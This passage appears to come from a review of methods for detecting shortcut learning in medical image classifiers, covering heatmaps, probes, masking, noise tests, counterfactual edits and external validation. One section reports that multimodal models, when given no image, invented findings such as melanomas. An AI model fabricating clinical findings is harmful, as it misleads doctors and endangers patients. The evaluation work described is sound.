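A heatmap shows locations, but some artifacts, such as a difference in overall brightness, have no specific location. Suppose the camera-only model from the two-clinic example averages the brightness of all pixels and multiplies the result by a constant. Every pixel has the same gradient, so the input-gradient map is a uniform grey rectangle. Integrated gradients with a black starting image credits each pixel in proportion to its brightness, so its map is a copy of the photograph, including the outline of the mole. A doctor could easily mistake this copy for evidence that the model relies on the mole.

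Heatmaps also cannot distinguish between two features in the same place. A bedside X-ray makes the heart look larger, so the heatmap would highlight the heart whether the network recognises heart disease or recognises bedside X-rays by the size of the heart's shadow. Likewise, a heatmap that highlights a mole does not show whether the network uses the mole's structure or the camera's colour cast.

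Some maps misrepresent the model even without these problems. Sun and colleagues cite experiments in which gradient-based maps stayed much the same after researchers replaced the network's trained parameters with random ones. They also cite evidence that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights regions the network did not use. This can happen because Grad-CAM gives each grid a single weight, although the pattern may matter in some parts of the image and not others.

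In one comparison, five common explanation methods often gave very different maps for the same X-ray. On CheXpert, only 10% to 22% of the maps' heat fell within the region that experts outlined as diseased. Heat outside that region is therefore normal for these methods and is weak evidence of a shortcut on its own.

### Comparing three models region by region

OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, uses a statistical test instead of inspecting single maps. It can detect when a model relies on signals that people cannot see, provided that someone has recorded the attribute to test. Besides the model under test, it requires one trained to make the same diagnosis on data in which the attribute is balanced across the diagnoses, and another trained to predict the attribute.

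The method divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by how much heat they receive. It takes the median rank of each region over all test images to get one ranking per model. It then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict from the rankings of the tested model and the model that predicts the attribute, and correlates what remains. If this partial correlation is high, the tested model's ranking differs from the balanced model's in a similar way to the ranking of the model that predicts the attribute.

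Achara and colleagues tested this with the patient's sex rather than an artifact. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays, all but 50 of which showed women with fluid or men without it. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for a second network, depending on how they divided the image. In a similar experiment with brain scans and Alzheimer's disease, it was 0.89. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation for ResNet-50 on the X-rays fell towards zero.

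The experiment also included a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values to see what information they contain. A probe identified patients' sex with an AUC of 0.924 from the biased ResNet-50 and 0.909 from the balanced one. The two models therefore contained almost the same information about sex, but the balanced one was much more accurate for the patients whom the biased model handled worst. A developer who relied on the probe alone would have misjudged one of the models.

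OSCAR's maps were less useful for removing the shortcut from X-rays. When the researchers reduced the influence of the suspect regions in a network that recognised blond hair in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%. Doing the same with chest X-rays raised it only from 26% to 30% for ResNet-50 and slightly lowered it for the other network. The researchers suggest this is because signs of sex are spread across the chest, partly because of the shadow of breast tissue, and fluid does not always collect in the same place.

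The method could also test whether a model relies on the scanner if someone had recorded which scanner took each image, but these experiments did not include such a test. It assumes that the same region contains roughly the same anatomy in every image, which rules out most photographs of moles. Its permutation test shuffles the regions to see how often a high correlation arises by chance, and may overstate the significance of the results because neighbouring regions are far from independent. ResNet-50 supplies only 49 values per map, which OSCAR enlarges and divides into more than 49 regions.

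### Early and late layers

The first layers of a network respond to small patterns in an image, such as edges and grain, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used this order to look for shortcuts. After training a network to detect pneumothorax, they froze it and attached linear probes at several depths. Each probe predicted the diagnosis from its layer's values, averaged over the whole image.

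They measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its output from 0.5, so an output of 0.9 or 0.1 has a confidence of 0.4. If a probe near the start of the network is already confident, the diagnosis must be predictable from very simple patterns, which is suspicious for a disease that is hard to see.

To test the idea, Boland and colleagues added artifacts to CheXpert X-rays so that the artifacts matched the diagnosis perfectly. They used either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random position. The network trained with noise was far too confident in its earliest layers compared with a network trained on clean images. The squares caused substantial overconfidence only in later layers. The averaging in the probes may contribute to this difference, because noise changes the average over the whole image while a small square hardly affects it.

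The networks used these artifacts. When the noise had matched the diagnosis perfectly in training, the network found every pneumothorax in test images with noise and none in images without it. Boland and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate, layer by layer, a model trained on a small set of clean images. This reduced the difference in detection rates between images with and without the artifact from 100 percentage points to 38 for noise, and to 8 for the square in a fixed position. This method requires a set of images known to be free of the artifact, but it doesn't require a label for every training image.

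Layer-wise probes can therefore reveal an artifact that has no specific location in the image, which is difficult to do with heatmaps. But the researchers identified overconfidence by comparing the network with one trained on the same images without the artifact. A developer with a real dataset has no such network, so high confidence in the early layers could also mean that the disease is easy to recognise.

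### Chest drains and scanners in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues applied these probes to real artifacts in 2026. They froze the ResNet-50 image network of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and attached 17 probes to it. The last probe produced the pneumothorax AUCs reported earlier, 0.840 with chest drains and 0.812 without.

This gap looks much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but the two studies made different comparisons. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled drains only in patients with a pneumothorax, so they compared those with and without a drain against the same set of patients without a pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. If a drain raises every output by the same amount, its effect cancels out when all the patients compared have one. The difference of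 0.028 is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the model relies on drains.

The confidence curves are more informative, though not conclusive. Confidence stayed low until the 13th of the network's 16 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for those without one. Among patients without a pneumothorax, it was higher in images with drains. Pedersen and colleagues consider the late rise consistent with a local artifact such as a drain. But confidence also rose in patients who had a pneumothorax and no drain, so the network may just be recognising the disease in its late blocks.

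To study the effect of scanners, the team used a Spanish collection with images from two manufacturers. In the pneumothorax task, the probes' confidence jumped at the third block, much as it had with the planted noise. But the test set included only four pneumothorax cases from one manufacturer, whose images also carry the "R" mentioned earlier. The researchers could not tell whether the probes had picked up the scanner's noise, the letter or neither. A second task, recognising an enlarged heart, showed no clear sign of a shortcut.

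The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled the drains of patients with a pneumothorax, and a network trained on those labels had labelled everyone else. The team looked closely at five images and found a drain in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but such errors could create part of the gap in AUC, because if some healthy patients in the "no drain" group have drains, the model's outputs for them rise and the group's AUC falls.

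### Combining several tests

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods in one free software package. Most of them need only each image's embedding (the list of numbers a network computes from the image), the diagnosis, and an attribute such as sex. A hospital could use these methods on a model whose workings the vendor keeps secret, if the vendor supplies the embeddings. Some methods train probes, some search for clusters, and others compare groups statistically. The package counts how many methods detect a possible problem.

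The researchers first tested 12 methods on artificial embeddings, in which they could shift some of the numbers between two groups by a known amount. Three methods flagged a shift every time even when there was none. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to flag a shift eliminated these false positives, but it also missed a small shift of 0.2 standard deviations, which only five methods flagged. Four methods never flagged a shift, even the largest one.

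The results on real chest X-rays are harder to interpret. On CheXpert, six to eight of 13 methods detected the patient's sex, depending on the network. Without the three methods that always raise an alarm, three to five of the remaining ten detected it on CheXpert, and two or three did on a second collection, MIMIC-CXR.

Cajas and colleagues report that linear probes detected sex but missed race, while other methods detected both. They infer that networks store information about race in a more complicated form, which an audit based only on probes would miss. But the evidence for race is weak. The five methods that usually flagged race include the three unreliable ones and a fourth that also gives constant false alarms when embeddings have 512 numbers, the largest size in the artificial tests. One of the networks used for the X-rays produces embeddings with 768 numbers.

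The package has been tested on sex, age and race, but not on scanners, rulers or drains. Cajas and colleagues note that its heatmap-based methods work poorly for signals that move around the image, such as the cables of a heart monitor. All the benchmarked methods also require someone to choose and record the attribute first. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into many separate features, can be used without this step, but a person then has to work out what each feature means.

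Cajas and colleagues describe an alarm as a reason to investigate further, because information in an embedding may have no effect on the diagnosis.

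## The case for controlled tests

Saying that a model relies on a ruler means that its output would be different if the ruler were absent. Audits, probes and heatmaps support this causal claim only indirectly. A controlled test changes one factor, holds the rest fixed and measures the change in the output.

A trained model can process the same image with and without a ruler, and the first run doesn't affect the second. Drug trials usually have to compare groups of different people, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Winkler and co-workers tested a network on photographs of the same moles with and without ink. They didn't need access to the network's internal values, so a hospital could run the same test on a product it has bought.

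Changing only one factor is difficult. Covering an organ also adds a black shape to the image, and pasting in a ruler also hides some skin.

### Withholding the image

The simplest test removes the whole image. It suits multimodal models, which use both text and images to answer questions about a scan. If a model answers correctly without the scan, its score is not evidence that it can read scans.

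Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested four leading models from 2025 on six standard benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy with images, and the share was highest on medical benchmarks. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than all the multimodal models and, on average, more than 10% higher than radiologists.

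The figure of 70–80% includes lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consisted of yes-or-no questions, where random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model with 75% accuracy on such questions would keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing. The text-only model is stronger evidence, because guessing among the four options in ReXVQA gives only 25%.

The wording of the test also affects the result. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Benchmark designers often use such explicit instructions to find questions that don't require the image, so they probably miss some. Without a warning, the models usually described a picture that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro's invented findings included melanomas and heart attacks, which would be dangerous if an image failed to upload and nobody noticed.

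Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy questions fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the procedure also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. With five options per question, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of the questions. The models tend to get the remaining questions wrong, which may be why 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

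The preprint had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate* reported on it. Hongye Zeng, a radiology AI researcher at UCLA who was not involved in the research, told the outlet that new evaluations should check whether a model uses the image or just the clinical context.

Testing a model without the image can show whether it relies on cues in the question, but can't show whether it relies on artifacts in the image. A model that fails this test may still depend on an artifact, such as a ruler, when it is given the image.

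### Covering the organ

A tester can look for artifacts by covering the organ and leaving the rest of the image visible. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this with 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained some networks on full images, some on images with the lungs blacked out, and some on the lungs alone. Some masks followed the exact outline of the lungs. Others followed a rectangle around them, because a lung-shaped hole still shows the shape of the lungs.

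Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle removed had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple classifier given only the patient's birth year and sex and the projection had AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60. The area outside the rectangle therefore contains more information about the diagnosis than these three facts do.

This result describes the dataset but does not prove that a network trained on full images uses the same information, so Sourget and colleagues also tested the full-image networks on masked images. For all five conditions they studied, these networks did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. When only the exact lung outlines were visible, the AUC for three of the conditions was close to or below 0.5.

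That comparison has two weaknesses. A pair of lungs on a black background looks unlike any training image, so a network may fail on it even if it normally uses the lungs. Some signs of disease also lie outside the lung outline, such as an enlarged heart or fluid at the edge of the chest. To check for such signs, the researchers asked a radiology resident to diagnose 75 images, three for each condition and type of masking. In images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of 35 conditions, and one was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This suggests that the networks used something that doctors would not consider a sign of disease. But the test had only one reader, who was not told the projection and also found many unmasked images difficult.

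The same test gave misleadingly reassuring results on photographs of the retina. Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.58 for those given only the rest of the image. One would expect this pattern from a model without a shortcut.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the disc-only networks to 1.0. These networks had learned to associate a large visible disc with glaucoma. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease, and doctors instead compare the disc with the hollow at its centre. Disc size also differs between populations, so the shortcut could harm some groups more than others. But a black background makes disc size unusually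 easy to measure, so a network trained on full photographs may rely on it less.

### Sanity tests with nothing but noise

Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, went a step further and removed all recognisable anatomy. They had built a classifier for pancreatic cancer from 82 normal CT scans and 82 scans of patients with pancreatic tumours or cysts. To make a noise image, their program worked as follows:

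1. It subtracted each slice of the scan from the next. Neighbouring slices show nearly the same anatomy, so mostly noise remained.
2. It cut the result into patches of 30 by 30 pixels and discarded patches that still contained edges.
3. It averaged the remaining patches and enlarged the average to the size of a normal slice.

The researchers trained a separate model on each of four versions of the scans and tested it on held-out scans of the same version.

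| Version of the scan | AUC |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Full scan | 0.95 |
| Everything except the pancreas | 0.97 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

If the models had recognised cancer, the first version should have given the best result and the last an AUC of about 0.5. The order was probably reversed because the two groups came from different public collections. The normal scans came from Philips and Siemens scanners, and the others from General Electric scanners. Even the AUC of 0.82 for the pancreas alone is doubtful, because scanner noise is also present inside the organ.

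Each held-out set contained only 17 scans, but the pancreas-only model was significantly worse than the models trained on full scans and on scans without the pancreas. The noise test is easier to interpret than the test that removes the pancreas. Pancreatic cancer can block the bile ducts or spread to the liver, so a scan without the pancreas may still show real signs of it. A noise image contains hardly any such signs, although larger patients produce noisier scans.

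Mahmood and colleagues recommend these tests because they require no data from other hospitals. Developers can run them early, before turning to an independent test set, which regulators discourage them from using repeatedly. But a dataset that passes the noise test may still contain other artifacts, such as differences in positioning or cropping. An AUC of 0.98 shows only that a model can predict the diagnosis from noise in this dataset. To measure how much the full-scan model depends on noise, developers would have to change the noise in full scans and run that model again.

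### Adding an artifact

When a tester suspects a particular artifact, the most direct test is to add it to images that lack it. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2022) defines a spurious score for this test. The tester starts with images that lack the artifact and that the model does not assign to the class linked with it. The score is the share of these images that the model assigns to that class once the artifact is added.

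Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a skin classifier links rulers with melanoma. The hospital has 400 images without rulers, and the classifier labels 300 of them benign. The hospital pastes a ruler beside the mole in each of those 300, and the classifier now labels 66 of them malignant. The spurious score is 66/300, or 0.22.

Some of these images may have switched because the ruler covered skin or added a sharp edge. A neutral patch, such as a plain grey strip of the same size in the same position, serves as a control. If 15 of the 300 images switch with the strip, its score is 0.05, which leaves a difference of 0.17 that the hospital can attribute to the ruler's appearance. If 60 images had switched with the strip, the difference would be only 0.02. The classifier would then be sensitive to any object beside the mole, which is also a fault but requires a different remedy.

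Adebayo and colleagues used the score to build models with known behaviour. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They called a model "spurious" if its score for one of their artifacts was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores for all artifacts and classes were below 0.1. These cutoffs suit an experiment that needs clearly different models, but they are not safety limits. A classifier with a score of 0.09 would count as normal, even though a ruler in the image would turn 9% of its benign results into false alarms.

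The score also depends on the model's cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, an image whose output rises from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a switch, but one whose output rises from 0.05 to 0.45 does not. Reporting the average change in output alongside the score avoids this problem. The tester also has to choose the right class when counting switches. Stickers may push a model towards "benign", and a test that counts only switches to "malignant" would miss this.

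A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because the pasted ruler may not look enough like the rulers in the training images. Winkler and colleagues found that scale bars from some manufacturers disrupted a network while others had no significant effect. A tester should therefore try several versions of an artifact before ruling it out.

### Matching the test set

Testers can't edit an X-ray to change factors such as the hospital department or the urgency of the referral. They can instead choose test patients so that the factor no longer correlates with the diagnosis. A model that relied on the factor will then do worse. Unlike adding a ruler to an image, this method compares different patients, so it controls only for the characteristics used to match them.

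*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2019) describes a controlled test of a network that predicts hip fractures. Marcus Badgeley and co-workers used a test set that included 207 X-rays with a fracture. They paired each one with an X-ray without a fracture from a patient whose recorded details were as similar as possible. They repeated the matching with more and more details and measured the same network's AUC each time.

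| Details matched between patients with and without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus hospital details such as scanner, department and order priority | 0.52 |

After full matching, the network was no better than guessing (AUC 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex would have missed the problem. Hospital details alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the images did, and adding the images did not improve the predictions.

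The table doesn't show how much each detail contributed. For example, matching on symptoms also equalised the odds of a fracture on the two most common scanners, so part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanner. Matching can also remove legitimate information. A network that recognises thin bones, a real risk factor for fractures, would lose some of its AUC once the patients were matched on age. A drop after matching therefore shows that the network relied on something correlated with the matched details, which may or may not be a shortcut.

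The study is a poor guide to how well networks can detect fractures, because its network had learned its features from everyday photographs, reduced each X-ray to ten numbers and had only 572 fracture images to learn from. Badgeley and co-workers repeated the test on a stronger model from Australia, which first located the hip and then examined it at high resolution. The Australian model's AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, which is good evidence that the matched details did not explain its success. However, the Australian records included fewer details to match on.

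The team also tested how a network's hidden reliance on patient details could affect a doctor's judgement. A doctor who knows that a patient is old and has fallen might treat the network's output as independent evidence, although the network may already have used signs of the same facts. In a simulation, combining the output with the patient's details as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84. A model trained on both the image and the details reached 0.86, because it could learn how they overlapped.

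Stratified evaluation controls for the same kind of factor without discarding patients, as in the comparison of pneumothorax patients with and without chest drains. It works well for one or two factors, but ten yes-or-no factors divide the patients into 1,024 groups, most of which would be nearly empty. Matching can handle more factors, though the matches become less exact. Both methods require records of the relevant factors.

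### Editing images with a generative model

Some features cannot be pasted in convincingly or controlled by choosing patients. For these, generative image models can produce a counterfactual image, an edited copy of a real image in which one feature has changed. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a free program that edits chest X-rays according to a short text such as "right upper lobe mass". The program combines a model that generates chest X-rays from text with a standard editing technique. This technique adds noise to the real image and then removes it, guided by the text, so much of the patient's anatomy remains.

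Cooke and colleagues took X-rays with no abnormal findings, added one of six findings to each, and ran the original and edited versions through four existing models. Adding one finding often raised the models' outputs for the others. In Ark+, the least affected model overall, adding a lung mass raised the outputs for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use signs of one disease as a shortcut for another. They did not test artifacts such as side markers or scanner noise, although a suitable image editor could change those too.

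Editing an image can leave traces, and a classifier may respond to them instead of the intended change. Cooke and colleagues asked two radiology readers to assess 800 edited images without knowing what the program had been told to add. The readers considered 93% realistic and found the requested disease in 89–99% of cases for six findings. The researchers dropped two other findings, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because the program added them less reliably. They acknowledge that the 93% may be too optimistic because the readers had no real X-rays for comparison.

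The readers also looked for unrequested changes. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of images meant to show fluid in the lungs and in 35–50% of images for each of the other findings. A model that detects an enlarged heart after an edit meant to add pneumonia may therefore be correct. This weakens the evidence for shortcuts between diseases, especially where the heart is involved.

Another check compares the original X-ray with both the edited image and a real X-ray of the same patient taken after the disease had developed. The edited images were closer to the originals by one measure of similarity, but the real later images were closer by two others. The program therefore preserves the patient's anatomy fairly well, though how well depends on the measure.

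A separate classifier can check whether an edit worked. Jin and colleagues trained one to recognise rulers with 98.5% accuracy, then ran it on skin images they had repainted to improve model training. The edits had added rulers to fewer than half of the benign images and removed them from fewer than half of the malignant ones. A tester who assumed that every edit had succeeded would underestimate how strongly a model relied on rulers.

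People can't see every trace that a network can detect, so even convincing images need a control. Two of the models tested with RoentMod tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever disease the program had added. This could be a shortcut or a reaction to the editing. Running the same X-rays through the program but requesting a normal image would help distinguish the two, much as the grey strip does for the ruler. Pairs of real images, such as the ultrasound pictures that Lin and colleagues compared before and after annotation, avoid the problem but exist for few artifacts.

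### Letting the classifier guide the edit

With RoentMod, the tester decides what to change in the image. Other methods start from the classifier and look for a change that would alter its decision. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes such a method for images of the retina. A generative model makes small changes until the classifier switches to a chosen diagnosis, and ophthalmologists and AI researchers judge whether the result looks realistic.

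In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. They combined counterfactual images with the judgement of dermatologists, who can describe visible differences in medical terms. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that one classifier had wrongly associated hairy skin with melanoma. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) also relies on a team of experts to turn generated images into hypotheses about what a model has learned.

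Generated images suggest hypotheses that still need testing, because each image may change several features at once. If the hair becomes denser and the skin darker, a dermatologist may notice only the hair. The next step is to change the hair alone and measure the spurious score. This search also can't reveal a classifier's reliance on a feature that the generative model can't produce.

### Retraining with more or less of an attribute

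The most demanding test changes the model instead of the image. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed it in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) for attributes such as age, which can affect both a patient's risk of disease and a model's errors. Age is harder to judge than an artifact because a model may have good reason to use it. They count age's influence as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its accuracy.

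Their method tests whether a model's unfairness changes with the amount of information about age that it holds:

1. The researchers give a network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. Both use the same internal features.
2. In training, they multiply the influence of the age output on those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features hold more information about age, and a negative one removes some of it.
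3. They freeze each trained network and use a linear probe to measure how accurately its features predict age.
4. They measure unfairness by how steeply the network's true and false positive rates change with age.
5. They calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unfairness across all the networks.

If networks with less information about age tend to be fairer, that negative correlation points to a shortcut. Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks for each dataset, using 25 factors and five random starting points for each factor. For fluid around the lungs, they used three versions of ChestX-ray14. They widened the age gap between patients with and without the condition in one version and removed the gap in another. They also tested a skin classifier on acne.

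| Task | Difference in mean age between patients with and without the condition | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Same, with a larger age gap | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Same, balanced by age | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The chest X-ray results are what one would expect if the test works, and they confirm that a probe alone can't detect reliance. Networks that predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years held about the same amount of information about age. Among them, those trained on balanced data had an average performance gap of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on data with the larger age gap. Networks trained on the data with the larger age gap also had a higher average AUC than those trained on the original data (0.901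 compared with 0.882), so a developer who looked only at the AUC would have preferred the less fair networks.

The acne result is less clear. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was not the main cause of the classifier's unequal performance, since the correlation of −0.177 was not statistically significant. But it is not far from the −0.224 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays. The p-value depends on how many networks they train, and with twice as many, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.01. They do point out that the test detects only whether a shortcut is statistically present and doesn't measure its strength.

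The method also requires training to produce networks that vary widely in how much information about age they hold. If they all hold similar amounts, the correlation is unreliable. Having few patients in some age groups can also make the test results misleading, because the measure of unfairness becomes unstable.

In another experiment, on enlarged hearts in CheXpert, networks that held more information about patients' race tended to be less fair (rank correlation 0.469). The correlation is positive here because the researchers measured the probe's accuracy instead of its error. Some of the retrained networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the test can also produce a better model.

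A developer could replace age with the scanner or the hospital and measure how error rates differ between scanners or hospitals, though Brown and colleagues did not try this. The developer would need a record of that attribute for every patient, the original training data and enough computing power to train more than a hundred networks. A hospital that buys a finished product usually has neither the data nor the right to retrain the model, but it can still cover parts of its own images, add rulers to them or match its own patients.

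## The case for testing on images from other hospitals

Testing a model on images from other hospitals can reveal its reliance on artifacts that nobody suspected. In a controlled test, someone has to think of the ruler before pasting it in, or of the scanner before matching patients on it. But if a model relies on any artifact peculiar to the hospitals that supplied its training data, that artifact will be absent elsewhere or will have a different relation to the disease, and the AUC will fall. The test also measures how well the model works somewhere new, which is what a buyer most wants to know. It uses real images, so there are no traces of editing to confuse the result.

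Many researchers consider it essential to test on images from other hospitals. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a 2026 review, calls independent validation at several centres the "non-negotiable minimum standard".

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), they knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for reading X-rays work at outside hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, the ChestX-ray14 collection), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained models on the NIH and Mount Sinai images, separately and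 together, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

| Training data | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, far above its result at either hospital alone. As in the example of the two skin clinics, the pooled result is higher because an image's source helps predict the diagnosis. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. Based on the pneumonia rates, about 73% of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. To reach 0.931, the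 network must have ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, compared with only 73% to 81% of pairs within a hospital.

The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, significantly below its 0.931 on images from the training hospitals. The outside test showed that the higher figure was inflated, without anyone needing to suspect that the network was using the hospital as a signal. But the size of the drop is a poor guide to which network is best. This network's AUC fell the most in Indiana but was still the highest there, while the NIH network's fell the least and was the lowest. Scoring the two training hospitals separately would also have exposed the inflated figure, without any outside images.

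A further experiment gives better evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. Zech and colleagues trained models on 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying how the cases were split between them. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana, the new hospital. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The confidence intervals for the Indiana results are wide and overlap, so the drop in Indiana is less certain than the false gain on the pooled images.

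A network trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. The metal side markers strongly influenced the predictions, but covering them would not have been enough to hide the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

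Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. The researchers looked at the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model built for this hospital could have used these differences between the images to help predict it. Testing on another hospital's images might have revealed a loss of accuracy, but someone would still have had to look at the images to find out why.

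Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Halving its width would take about four times as many cases, or roughly 15,000 X-rays at Indiana's pneumonia rate. The networks trained at a single hospital showed no statistically significant drop in performance in Indiana, but with so few cases this is weak evidence that they generalised.

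A lower AUC at another hospital can also have causes other than a shortcut. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a patient as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to leave the ward, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. If the Indiana patients had milder pneumonia, it would be harder to detect even for a network that used only the lungs. Cleaner labels or more obvious cases at another hospital may also mislead by raising the AUC above the training hospital's.

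### Confounders that travel with the disease

Testing on images from another hospital reveals a shortcut only if the signal the model relies on is less closely linked to the diagnosis there. Zech and colleagues pointed out that some of these links don't weaken between hospitals. Chest drains accompany treated pneumothorax almost everywhere, so a model that detects drains may generalise well and still be of little use to an emergency doctor, who needs to find untreated cases.

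The COVID-19 pandemic produced a clearer counterexample. Many published networks for detecting the disease in chest X-rays had learned from collections in which all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the others from another. Any difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and tested them on outside data. They used two datasets:

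- The first resembled the data behind the published networks. Its COVID-19 images came from a repository of 408 X-rays that volunteers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 other images came from ChestX-ray14.
- The second was meant to be fairer, because all its images came from one region of Spain. Several hospitals supplied 1,596 images for the COVID-19 group, and a single hospital supplied 96,270 images for the comparison group, over a different period.

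Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from it and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish data had an AUC of 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks trained on the first dataset lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and those trained on the Spanish data lost about three fifths. Drawing both groups from one region did not prevent the loss.

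The researchers tested two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks lost just as much performance. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had normal lungs, but counting only patients in whom a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap.

They then looked for the signals behind it. Saliency maps often highlighted side markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To test the markers, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The network's output for the patient without COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%, while the output for the other patient fell but stayed above 98%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Because this test used a single pair of images, it shows how large a marker's effect can be but not how often a marker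 changes the diagnosis.

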